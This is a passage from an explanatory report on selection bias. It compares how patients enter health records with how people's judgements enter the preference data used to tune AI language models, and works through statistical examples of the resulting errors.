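# Selection effects in who supplies human feedback, and which corrections carry over from health-record research

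## How patients enter health records and how people's judgements enter AI training

Selection effects arise when the people who supply data differ from those who do not in the thing under study. They affect research on electronic health records. They also affect the training of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers tune these models on people's judgements of their answers. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) plotted two patients' blood pressure over time, including the stretches that nobody measured. The first patient has a single reading on file, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The second has none, because the pressure stayed in the normal range and either the patient or the clinician saw no need to check it. An average of the readings on file would therefore overstate the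 typical blood pressure of both patients.

An electronic health record is the digital version of a paper chart. It can hold diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, doctors' notes and X-ray images. A US government glossary entry, *Electronic health record (EHR)*, describes it as a digital record "created over time from one or more visits". This creates a problem for researchers because the timing of visits depends partly on how ill patients feel. In a planned study, staff set the dates of follow-up appointments in advance, but in ordinary care people see the doctor more often when they feel ill, and the doctor writes down what matters for that consultation. Sick patients therefore generally leave more data behind than healthy ones, as Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*. Data can also be missing because they are held elsewhere.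 A full history usually requires files from many providers, according to the US government guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, so a patient with no readings in one hospital's system may have plenty in another's.

### The visit and the test

A blood value enters a health record only if the patient visits and somebody orders the test and records the result. Whether the patient visits depends on health and on access to care. Du, Shi and Mukherjee (2025), in *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes*, report how often patients visited and had blood glucose measured in the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which links patients' genetic data to their health records. They followed 26,442 patients for the first five years after enrolment. In that time 90.5% made at least one visit, but only 40.8% had at least one glucose measurement, so about half of all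 the patients visited but had no glucose value recorded. The median number of visits was 8 and the maximum was 190. Among patients with any glucose values, the median number of values was 3. The patients were already a selected group when follow-up began, because the project enrolled only people who consented and recruited mainly through one university health system, missing people who never reached it.

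Either gate can depend on the quantity that the researcher wants to know. Du and colleagues use *informative presence* to mean that whether or when a person shows up at all is related to that quantity, and *informative observation* to mean that, once the person has shown up, whether anyone records the quantity is related to its value. Sisk and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, informative presence concerns whether data exist at a given moment, whichever gate was responsible, while informative observation concerns the timing and frequency of a series of measurements. They give the example of two patients in intensive care, one of whom had far more glucose tests than the other, probably because that patient's glucose was much higher and less stable.

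Suppose a diabetic sees the doctor every week because of high blood sugar. Sisk and colleagues would class this as informative observation because the visits are frequent, while Du and colleagues would class it as informative presence because the blood sugar drives the visits. This report uses Du and colleagues' terms from here on. They separate whether a patient arrives from whether the visit yields a measurement, a distinction with a direct counterpart in AI feedback. The distinction also shows that the second blood-pressure patient's missing reading is ambiguous. It comes from informative presence if the patient stayed at home, but from informative observation if the patient came and the doctor saw no reason to measure blood pressure. The two cases may need different remedies, even though the record of readings looks the same.

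### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. In the easiest case, the missing values are a random subset of all values, but researchers don't expect this of health records. The more useful category is *missing at random*, which means that, given what the record contains, whether a value is observed is unrelated to the value itself. The name is confusing because the gaps may follow a strong pattern, as long as recorded facts account for it.

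Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate this with simulated blood pressures. Among people without heart disease, they set the average systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading) at 110 for the young and 120 for the elderly. They then deleted readings with a probability of 80% for the young and 20% for the elderly. If the two groups are equally large, the true average is 115, but the surviving readings average 118 because most of them belong to elderly people. Within each age group, though, the surviving and deleted readings have the same distribution. A researcher who knows everyone's age can therefore average each group separately, weight the two averages by group size, and recover the true average of 115.

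Body weight is harder to handle because a doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight. Among people of the same age, sex and medical history, the heavier ones will still have more weights on file, so sorting patients by recorded facts no longer removes the difference. Such data are *missing not at random*, meaning that whether a value is recorded depends on the value itself, even among otherwise similar patients. Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that no test on the data can show whether they are missing in this way, since the test would need the missing values. Researchers have to judge from background knowledge of how the gaps came about.

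Sisk and colleagues hold that informative presence implies data missing not at random, and that nobody intended to collect the missing values. Under the broader definition adopted here, informative presence doesn't always imply this. If blood sugar and clinic visits are related only through age and known diagnoses, an analysis that accounts for both can still treat the gaps as missing at random. It can't if the relation also depends on something unrecorded, such as how readily a person worries about symptoms. Du and colleagues built their joint model of visits, recordings and blood values partly to handle visits that depend on such unrecorded factors.

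### From a comparison to a tuned model

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then tune it towards the answers that people want, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes preference data as the substitute for that formula. *Feedback* here means any human signal that developers use for tuning, whether a comparison of two answers, a rating, or a record of user behaviour such as copying an answer or retrying.

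The most common form of human feedback is the comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This is far easier than writing a good answer. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and some early projects used an eight-point scale to rule out ties, but developers commonly reduce the response to a winner and a loser before training. A rating scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt. Lambert cautions that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

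To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton trace its use back to the 1950s, for estimating the skill of players in board games and sports. Each answer receives a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

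A *reward model* learns to produce these scores, taking a prompt and an answer and returning a single number. During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula, so someone who never made a comparison contributes nothing to the calculation. If many people compare the same two answers and 70% of them choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85, regardless of who those people were.

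The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, often with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that an error in the reward model can misdirect everything that follows. The scores are the language model's only information about what people like, so a preference peculiar to the people who judged can carry over into the finished model.

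*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective just described, the best possible language model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the equation expresses the score through the language model itself: r(A) = β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) + c, where p is the answer's probability under the tuned model, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and c depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, c cancels. Developers can therefore substitute this expression into the formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected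 one. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula and learns from the same comparisons, so it doesn't protect against an unrepresentative set of judges.

### Who gives the feedback

According to Lambert, paid professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, usually through specialist data companies. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and long written instructions for raters. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Outsiders can learn little about these workers. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its complete human preference data along with its collection methods. He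 also notes that some feedback now comes from other AI models, in a proportion that nobody outside the companies knows. It is therefore uncertain how much any given model depends on human judges, and how much harm a skewed set of judges could do.

Volunteers supply judgements through public comparison sites. The best known is Arena, also called LMArena and earlier Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a public ranking. LMArena has said that it also shares some of the data it collects with model providers to help them improve their models, so a vote can affect models other than the two being compared. It publishes some of the data as well, including a set of 140,000 conversations announced in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

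The remaining feedback comes from people using a product. Some of it is deliberate, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button or chooses between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Lambert cautions that companies do not always train on such choices and may use them only to evaluate models. The European Union requires developers to disclose whether they trained on user interactions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the training included preference data. It also states that the training data may include conversations where a user pressed a feedback button or otherwise gave permission, as well as data from employees' use of internal versions. The summary does not give the amount of data from each source.

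Other signals from ordinary use are by-products, such as copying, sharing or skipping an answer. They cost the developer almost nothing to collect and don't interrupt the user, but they are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues separate preference from action, so that a copy appears only if the user liked the answer and was also inclined to act. Someone who asks a factual question may well copy a good answer into a document, but someone chatting for company rarely copies anything, even if they enjoy the conversation. A developer who counted every uncopied answer as a bad one would wrongly conclude that people dislike such conversations.

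### The clinic and the chatbot side by side

A chatbot session, a rating shift or an evening on Arena corresponds to a patient's visit, and rating or copying an answer corresponds to a test. The person's preference corresponds to the blood value. It is the quantity of interest, and it is recorded only if the person both turns up and gives a signal. Informative presence then means that people with certain preferences are more likely to take rating jobs or to use the chatbot at all. Informative observation means that what a person thinks of an answer affects whether that person reacts to it.

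A paid rater's job is to judge whatever pair of answers appears on the screen, so selection happens mostly in who takes the work and whom the data company hires. A visitor to Arena can read two answers and leave without voting, and a user of an ordinary chatbot can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for years. Among these users, who chooses to give feedback matters at least as much as who uses the service.

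Both kinds of gap in health records also occur in human feedback. If people copy answers to factual questions more often than small talk, the developer can use the stored prompts to adjust for the difference, much as a researcher does with age and blood pressure. But if a user presses thumbs-down only when an answer is bad enough to annoy them, whether their judgement is recorded depends on the judgement itself, just as a doctor may record a patient's weight because the patient is overweight.

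The parallel between health records and AI feedback is loose in two respects. First, a clinician usually decides whether to order a test, whereas users decide for themselves whether to react to an answer, so the person whose preference is being measured also controls whether it is recorded. Second, a glucose test that nobody ordered leaves a recognisable blank in the record, but when a user doesn't copy an answer, the log looks the same whether they disliked it or were satisfied just to read it.

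## What selective measurement has done to health research

When a doctor doesn't order a test, the missing result in the health record is evidence about the patient, because the doctor usually had a reason. Medical researchers have measured how much they can learn from the presence, number and timing of entries in a record, and how wrong a study's results can be if they ignore this information.

### Sicker patients have fuller records

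Researchers who want to know whether sick patients have more data in their records need a measure of sickness that doesn't depend on how much data there is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the grade anaesthetists give patients, from class 1 for a healthy person to class 4 for someone whose disease constantly threatens their life. The anaesthetist assesses the patient directly, may consult relatives and other doctors, and can order further tests if information is missing, so a patient with few records doesn't automatically count as healthy. Rusanov and colleagues drew 10,000 patients at random from about 24,000 eligible cases at three New York hospitals and counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result.

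Class 2 patients had 1.47 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. The ratio was 3.38 for class 3 and 5.05 for class 4. For days with medication orders, the class 4 ratio was 6.85. The raw averages for laboratory results differ less, at 2.9 days in class 1 and 9.4 in class 4, probably because the sample included many healthy people who had a lot of tests. Women in labour after an uncomplicated pregnancy and living organ donors made up 18% of the sample, and nearly all were in class 1 or 2. They averaged 6.5 days with results, against 3.4 for everyone else, because antenatal care and donor screening involve routine testing.

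The ratios matter because researchers often keep only patients with enough data, for example at least two readings of the same blood test. A quarter of the New York patients had no laboratory results that year and would fail any such rule. Stricter rules leave a sicker sample of patients. A developer who trained a model only on users with at least ten ratings would similarly favour people who readily rate answers. The study covers only people who had an anaesthetic, mostly at a large referral hospital, so the exact ratios may not hold in a family practice.

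### What the timing of a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether a doctor's decision to order a laboratory test predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked who was still alive three years after that period. For 233 of 272 types of test, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients had higher odds of dying for 211 of these types and lower odds for the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

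The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how much the time of a test can matter. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom test a patient's blood at 4 am unless they are worried. The time since the previous test also predicted survival. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

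For 174 types of test, adding the result, the timing or both improved a prediction of survival based on age, sex and race. In 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than the result did, and for most of the 174, a model with both did better than a model with either alone. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, leaving out diagnoses and medicines, and timing would probably add less to a model that included them. The hour of a test also predicts survival partly because early-morning tests mostly take place on hospital wards, although adjusting for the setting did not remove the effect. Agniel and colleagues conclude that researchers should model the pattern of testing as a source of information instead of treating it as noise.

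### Two diagnoses and the number of visits

Frequent visits can also make two conditions seem more closely related than they are. *Controlling for informed presence bias* (Goldstein, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2016) discusses the example of diabetes and depression. A doctor can record either condition only when the patient comes in, so each visit is another chance to record both.

Researchers usually express such a link as an odds ratio. The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no association. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes, 10% have depression and the two are unrelated. Half of the people visit often, and their doctors record 90% of the cases of each condition. The other half visit rarely, and their doctors record 10%. The recorded diagnoses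 are unrelated within each half, but in the combined data the odds of recorded depression are about 1.8 times as high among people with recorded diabetes as among the rest. This is because anyone with one diagnosis on file is probably a frequent visitor, whose other conditions are more likely to be recorded. Comparing only people who visit equally often removes the false association.

*Design Considerations for Running Health System Based Trials* (Goldstein, 2019) gives figures for another pair, depression and a diagnosis of weight loss. Patients with recorded depression had a median of 38 encounters, compared with 6 for those without. For weight loss, the medians were 45 and 7. With minimal adjustment, the odds ratio between the two conditions was 3.98. Adjusting for the number of encounters lowered it to 2.37, adjusting for other illnesses instead lowered it to 2.82, and adjusting for both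 lowered it to 2.30. Weight loss is an extreme case, since doctors record it in only about 9% of the patients who have it, compared with 64% for diabetes with complications. Goldstein and colleagues' 2016 simulations showed that adjusting for the number of encounters matters most for conditions that doctors often fail to record.

The lower odds ratio has to be checked against an outside standard, such as a survey in which everyone is asked the same questions, because the fall alone does not show that the lower figure is right. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) used health surveys to check the association between asthma and diabetes in young adults. The unadjusted records gave a much stronger association than the surveys, and methods that accounted for unequal use of care brought the estimate closer to the survey figure.

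### Use of care as a collider

Adjusting for visits can also introduce an error, as can limiting a study to people who use a service. In both cases the error comes from a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Even if the causes are unrelated in the population, they can become related among people with the same value of the collider. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* with gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which they assume are unrelated. Both conditions send people to a rheumatology clinic. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 people, of whom 10% have gout and 10% have rheumatoid arthritis.

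| Condition | People in the population | Chance of attending the clinic | People in the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gout and arthritis | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Gout only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Arthritis only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the population, 10% of people have arthritis, whether or not they have gout. In the clinic's records, arthritis appears in 13% of patients with gout (80 of 620) and 40% of patients without it (540 of 1,350). Patients without gout must have come to the clinic for some other reason, often arthritis, so gout appears to protect against arthritis. In Weiskopf and colleagues' own version, 1,427 of 10,000 patients attend the clinic, and those with gout appear to have 0.11 times the arthritis risk of those without it, although the true ratio is 1.

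The size and direction of the error depend on the four chances of attending. The odds ratio in the records equals the true odds ratio multiplied by

(chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with gout only × chance with arthritis only)

Here the factor is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.22. If each condition alone raised the chance of attending only to 20%, while both still raised it to 80%, the factor would be 2 and the conditions would seem positively associated. If only one condition affected attendance, the factor would be 1, so the odds ratio would be correct even though the clinic would still have too many patients with that condition.

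Weiskopf and colleagues warn that later adjustment cannot repair this kind of selection. Adding more patient characteristics to the analysis indeed won't help, but someone who knew the four chances could recover the population counts by dividing each count in the last column by its chance. Those chances have to come from outside the clinic's records, which don't include the people who stayed away.

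*Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in real records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The study compared patients who had a torn rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, with controls who had no tear. Doctors often use scans to confirm tears, but requiring a clear scan from every control tends to select people with other shoulder problems. People have their shoulders scanned because of pain or other symptoms, and a painful shoulder without a tear often has some other problem. Of the controls with scans, 54% had a previous shoulder injury, compared with 7% of controls chosen without requiring a scan.

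If diabetes makes those other problems more likely, the scanned controls will include too many diabetics. Type 1 diabetes was present in 4% of them, compared with 3% of the patients with tears and 1% of the other controls, which is close to the national rate. The adjusted odds ratio between type 1 diabetes and a tear was 1.78 without the scan requirement and 0.75 with it, so requiring a scan made diabetes look protective when it had looked like a risk factor.

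### When adjusting for visits adds bias

A less direct version of the problem is called *M-bias*. Take two influences that have nothing to do with each other. A family history of diabetes makes people more likely to develop diabetes, and also more likely to go for check-ups. Bereavement makes people more likely to become depressed, and also more likely to see a doctor. The arrows run as follows:

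diabetes ← family history → visits ← bereavement → depression

The arrows form the letter M when the two influences are drawn above the other three variables. In the whole population, this chain creates no association between diabetes and depression, because family history and bereavement are unrelated. Adjusting for visits creates an association. Among people who visit often, those without a family history tend to have another reason to visit, so more of them are bereaved. Frequent visitors with diabetes mostly have the family history, so fewer of them are bereaved and fewer are depressed.

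The false association is usually weak because it depends on every link between the two conditions. Suppose half of all people have the family history, half are bereaved, and everyone with at least one of the two visits often. The family history raises the risk of diabetes from 10% to 30%, and bereavement does the same for depression. In the whole population, 20% of people are depressed whether or not they have diabetes. Among frequent visitors, 21.4% of people with diabetes are depressed, compared with 23.9% of people without it. The gap is only 2.5 percentage points, even though the two influences completely determine who visits often. *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies* (Liu et al., 2012) likewise found in simulations that M-bias had little impact unless the associations with the collider were very strong, with relative risks above 8.

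Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2016 for these reasons that failing to adjust for visits is usually riskier than adjusting for them. Their argument is weaker if diabetes and depression lead to visits. The number of visits is then a direct collider, like attendance at the rheumatology clinic, and adjusting for it can cause a much larger error. *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* (2026), which used data from two Californian medical centres, reported adjusted results only as a secondary check because visits could be either a cause or a consequence of many of the diagnoses under study. At Stanford, patients with repeated pregnancy loss had a median of 31 visits, against 14 for the comparison group, and adjusting for visits weakened the associations considerably. At the University of California, San Francisco, the medians were 42.5 and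 41, and the adjustment made little difference.

Goldstein, Phelan and colleagues (2019), in *How and when informative visit processes can bias inference*, studied how visits distort the link between a biomarker (a measurable sign of health, such as blood sugar) and a later event, such as a heart attack. In their simulation, the biomarker influenced when patients came in. They varied the strength of this influence, the strength of the biomarker's link with the event, and the share of patients who also had scheduled visits. The estimates were biased only when both the influence and the link were strong, and the bias shrank when some visits were scheduled. They also compared health records with a randomised trial, in which visit timing did not depend on health. The records showed no bias where the true association was zero.

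Goldstein, Phelan and colleagues concluded that informative visits can exaggerate an association but cannot create one. This holds in their simulation, where the biomarker drove the visits. It doesn't hold for the gout example, where both conditions bring people to the clinic, or for two diagnoses that doctors can record only at a visit. Their finding that scheduled visits help is more practical, since it suggests that even a modest amount of data collected on a fixed plan is useful. Researchers who have only irregular visits can instead give less weight to data from periods of frequent observation, as Vader and colleagues did with transplant patients.

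### People who are ill but absent

Sick people appear in a hospital's records only if they can reach the hospital. In the United States, immigrants are more likely than other residents to lack adequate health insurance, and some avoid public services because they fear drawing attention to their own or a relative's legal status. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* (Fernández-Rhodes, Santana Aponte and Crookes, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of immigrants who had skipped or postponed care in the past year rose from 22% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, and from 43% to 58% among those who were probably undocumented.

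Their absence could make the recorded population look either sicker or healthier than the real one. New immigrants are healthier on average than the people around them, so leaving them out makes the recorded population look sicker. Those who put off care until a disease is severe add unusually serious cases to the records. Those who are ill and never seek care make the recorded population look healthier. Fernández-Rhodes and colleagues reason from causal diagrams and do not estimate which influence is largest. A similar ambiguity affects studies that draw their healthy comparison group from existing patients. *Area-Level Social Vulnerability and Severe COVID-19*, a study from Pennsylvania, drew its comparison group from people with at least one recent visit, which tends to exclude both people too healthy to need a doctor and people unable to get to one.

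The effects of need and access on health records can cancel out. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 people are ill, so the true rate is 20%. If everyone has access, 90% of the ill and 45% of the well see a doctor during the year. The records then contain 180 ill people and 360 well ones, and the apparent rate is 33%. If half of those 180 cannot afford the visit, 90 ill people remain and the apparent rate is 20%, which matches the true rate only by coincidence. If two thirds cannot afford it, the apparent rate falls to 14%. A researcher who knew only that sick people visit more often would expect the records to overstate illness, and would adjust the 14% down when it should go up.

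Some people are missing from one hospital's records because they get their care at another, so results can depend on which site supplied the data. Goldstein reported an odds ratio between cancer and diabetes of 1.69 across all facilities of one health system and 1.46 at its main medical centre. At two other facilities it was 0.89 and 1.08, neither clearly different from 1.

Care that patients receive elsewhere causes particular problems for research when it is more common in one group than in another. Yan (2025) calls this *differential observability* in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*. Her main example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If a patient returns to a different hospital, the first hospital's file looks the same as if the patient had stayed well.

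In one of Yan's simulations, two groups had the same true risk, but the hospital recorded nearly every event in the first group and only about 27% of events in the second. A model that left out group membership underestimated the risk equally in both groups. A model that included it was accurate for the first group but predicted far too low a risk for the second, because it had learned to treat unrecorded events as good health. This second model still looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, because the difference between the groups in how well average predictions matched recorded rates fell from 0.37 to almost zero. In another simulation, the groups differed in true risk and the hospital recorded events equally well in both, so including group membership was the right choice. Including it looked better against the recorded outcomes in both simulations, so a researcher could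 not use those outcomes to tell which situation applied.

The direction of the error can depend on whom the researcher counts. Weiskopf and colleagues consider whether low income raises the risk of gout, and argue that health records will exaggerate the link because both income and gout affect who gets care. Suppose an area has 1,000 people on low incomes and 1,000 on high incomes, and 100 people in each group have gout. In the high-income group, 90% see a doctor whether or not they have gout. In the low-income group, 80% of those with gout see a doctor, but only 30% of those without it do. Among recorded patients, gout then affects 23% of the low-income group and 10% of the high-income group. If the researcher instead divides each group's recorded cases by everyone in that group, the rates are 8% and 9%, and low income appears slightly protective.

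## State whose preferences should count and calculate the error from selection

In the example of gout and low income, the direction of the error depended on which people the researcher counted. Similarly, nobody can calculate the error in a set of preference responses without first choosing the *target population*, the people whose preferences the model is supposed to reflect. A developer might choose the current users, all the adults of a country, or everyone the model affects, including people who never use it but read text it has written. The developer must also decide whether each person, each session or each comparison gets equal weight.

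Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and can answer a certain kind of question briefly or at length. The longer answer is preferred by 70% of its 2,000 heavy users and 40% of its 8,000 light users. Heavy users have five sessions a week and ask three questions in each, while light users have one session a week and ask one question. The country has another 30,000 adults who don't use the chatbot, 30% of whom would prefer the longer answer. A further 10,000 people live abroad and only read text the chatbot wrote for others, and 20% of them would prefer the longer answer.

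| Target population | Unit with equal weight | Share preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | Person | 46% |
| Current users | Session | 57% |
| Current users | Comparison, one per question | 64% |
| All adults in the country | Person | 34% |
| Everyone affected | Person | 31% |

Every figure in the table is correct for its own target, and none contains selection error. Two favour the longer answer and three favour the shorter one. Training a reward model normally gives each comparison the same weight, so a developer who never considers whose preferences should count has in effect chosen comparisons as the unit, which gives the most weight to the people who supply the most comparisons.

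The right target also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would, in which case it is not a problem if they resemble the designers. They may supply evidence that the designers could not get on their own, which would favour people who know the subject. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a "mini-legislature" chosen at random to represent the community. A developer who asks pharmacists to check drug doses wants evidence, while one who asks the public how blunt a chatbot should be is closer to holding a vote and needs raters who represent the public.

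### The size of the error

Suppose the developer decides to count every current user once, so the correct figure is 46%. The chatbot shows every user the two answers side by side and invites them to pick one. Each heavy user has a 10% chance of responding, and each light user has a 1% chance.

| | Users | Prefer the longer answer | Response probability | Expected responses | Responses for the longer answer |
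|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2,000 | 70% | 10% | 200 | 140 |
| Light users | 8,000 | 40% | 1% | 80 | 32 |
| All users | 10,000 | 46% | 2.8% | 280 | 172 |

The longer answer wins 172 of 280 responses, or 61%, although most users prefer the shorter one. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these responses would score the longer answer 0.47 points above the shorter one, whereas one fitted to the preferences of all 10,000 users would score it 0.16 points below.

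The error follows from a short calculation. Let p be a person's response probability, and let y be 1 if the person prefers the longer answer and 0 otherwise. The expected number of responses is the sum of p over all users, and the expected number for the longer answer is the sum of p × y. Dividing both sums by the number of users turns them into means, so the share that the developer can expect to observe is approximately

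observed mean = mean(p × y) / mean(p)

Subtracting the true mean gives

observed mean − true mean = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of response probability p and preference y, so the error is this covariance divided by the mean response probability. The covariance is positive when people who prefer the longer answer are more likely to respond, and negative when they are less likely to. In the example, the covariance is mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y) = 0.0172 − 0.028 × 0.46 = 0.00432. Dividing it by 0.028 gives 0.154, the 15 percentage points between 46% and 61%.

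Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a version that holds exactly for any single dataset. It replaces each probability with 1 if the person responded and 0 if they did not.

All 10,000 users were present and saw the question, so this is a case of informative observation. It is a mild case because, within each group, responding is unrelated to preference. Answers are therefore missing at random given how much people use the chatbot, and a developer who knows this can correct the figure by weighting.

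### Why more responses do not help

The formula does not include the number of responses. If the chatbot had a million users in the same proportions, the developer would receive about 28,000 responses, and 61% of them would still favour the longer answer. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 6 percentage points to 0.6, making the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

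Raising everyone's response rate by the same factor doesn't reduce the error either. If a more prominent button doubled the rates to 20% and 2%, the covariance and the mean would both double, so the error would stay at 15 points. Narrowing the gap between the groups' rates would shrink it. If heavy users still responded at 10% but light users responded at 5%, the observed share would be 50%.

Meng splits the error into three factors:

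error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between responding and the preference, f is the fraction of the target population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the preference, which is largest when people are evenly divided. For the chatbot, the factors are 0.0525, 5.89 and 0.498. The correlation of about 0.05 makes the 280 responses about as accurate as the answers of 10 users picked at random, although most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small as negligible. The 28,000 responses from a million users are no more accurate.

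Correlations ten times smaller have misled election pollsters. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people selected to match American adults on traits such as gender and race. The 4,222 respondents in Texas estimated Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as a random sample of 19 would have, and the 88 in Wyoming only as accurately as a random sample of 17. Part of this loss of accuracy arises because the survey was matched to adults but compared with votes cast. But Trump's supporters were still underrepresented after Chooi adjusted for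 turnout, with a correlation of −0.0030.

Health surveys have had the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, and its April estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. For a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, the official figure fell within the margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by an average of 37 percentage points, and one with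 2,700 respondents by 14.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that ρ reflects all survey error, so a large value need not mean that the respondents were unrepresentative. Some may have misreported whether they were vaccinated. The objection is sound, and Bradley and colleagues describe ρ as a measure of total bias from any source. The reply also defends using large surveys to follow trends. That works only if the bias stays constant, but in the Facebook survey it grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

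Researchers could calculate ρ in these studies because they had the true figure from an election result or a vaccination register. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample responded. A past value may help. When Chooi corrected the 2024 survey using the correlation from 2016, the typical error in a state's Trump share fell from 13 points to 5, but this worked only because the correlation was similar in both elections. AI developers have no record of which answers all their users prefer. The nearest substitute would be a small random sample of users whom the developer persuades to answer.

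### When selection does no harm

The error disappears whenever the covariance is zero. This happens if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if heavy and light users respond at very different rates but like the longer answer equally often. An unrepresentative group of raters may be adequate for choosing between a correct and an incorrect sum, since nearly everyone wants the correct one, but badly misleading about length, tone or politics. Meng writes that data quality is always quality for a particular study, so a developer can't certify a pool of raters once and then use it for every question.

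Selection error sometimes changes no decision. If 80% of users prefer one answer to another and 90% of respondents do, the responses still identify the answer most users prefer. But the reward model would score the two answers 2.2 points apart instead of 1.4, and reinforcement learning might then sacrifice other qualities to get more of whatever distinguished the preferred answer. Selection also causes no error if the respondents are the target population. Few companies would say they want to please only the users who send feedback, but a company with that aim has no missing preferences.

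### When users write the prompts they judge

In the running example, every user saw the same two answers. In ordinary use people write their own prompts, so different people judge answers about kidney dialysis and answers about football. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this situation with a framework also used for drug trials. Each patient in a trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers see only one of them. The paper treats a prompt with its two answers as the drug and the person's choice as the outcome. Every person then has a potential choice for every prompt and pair of answers, including those they never see. The reward model has to predict the average of these potential choices.

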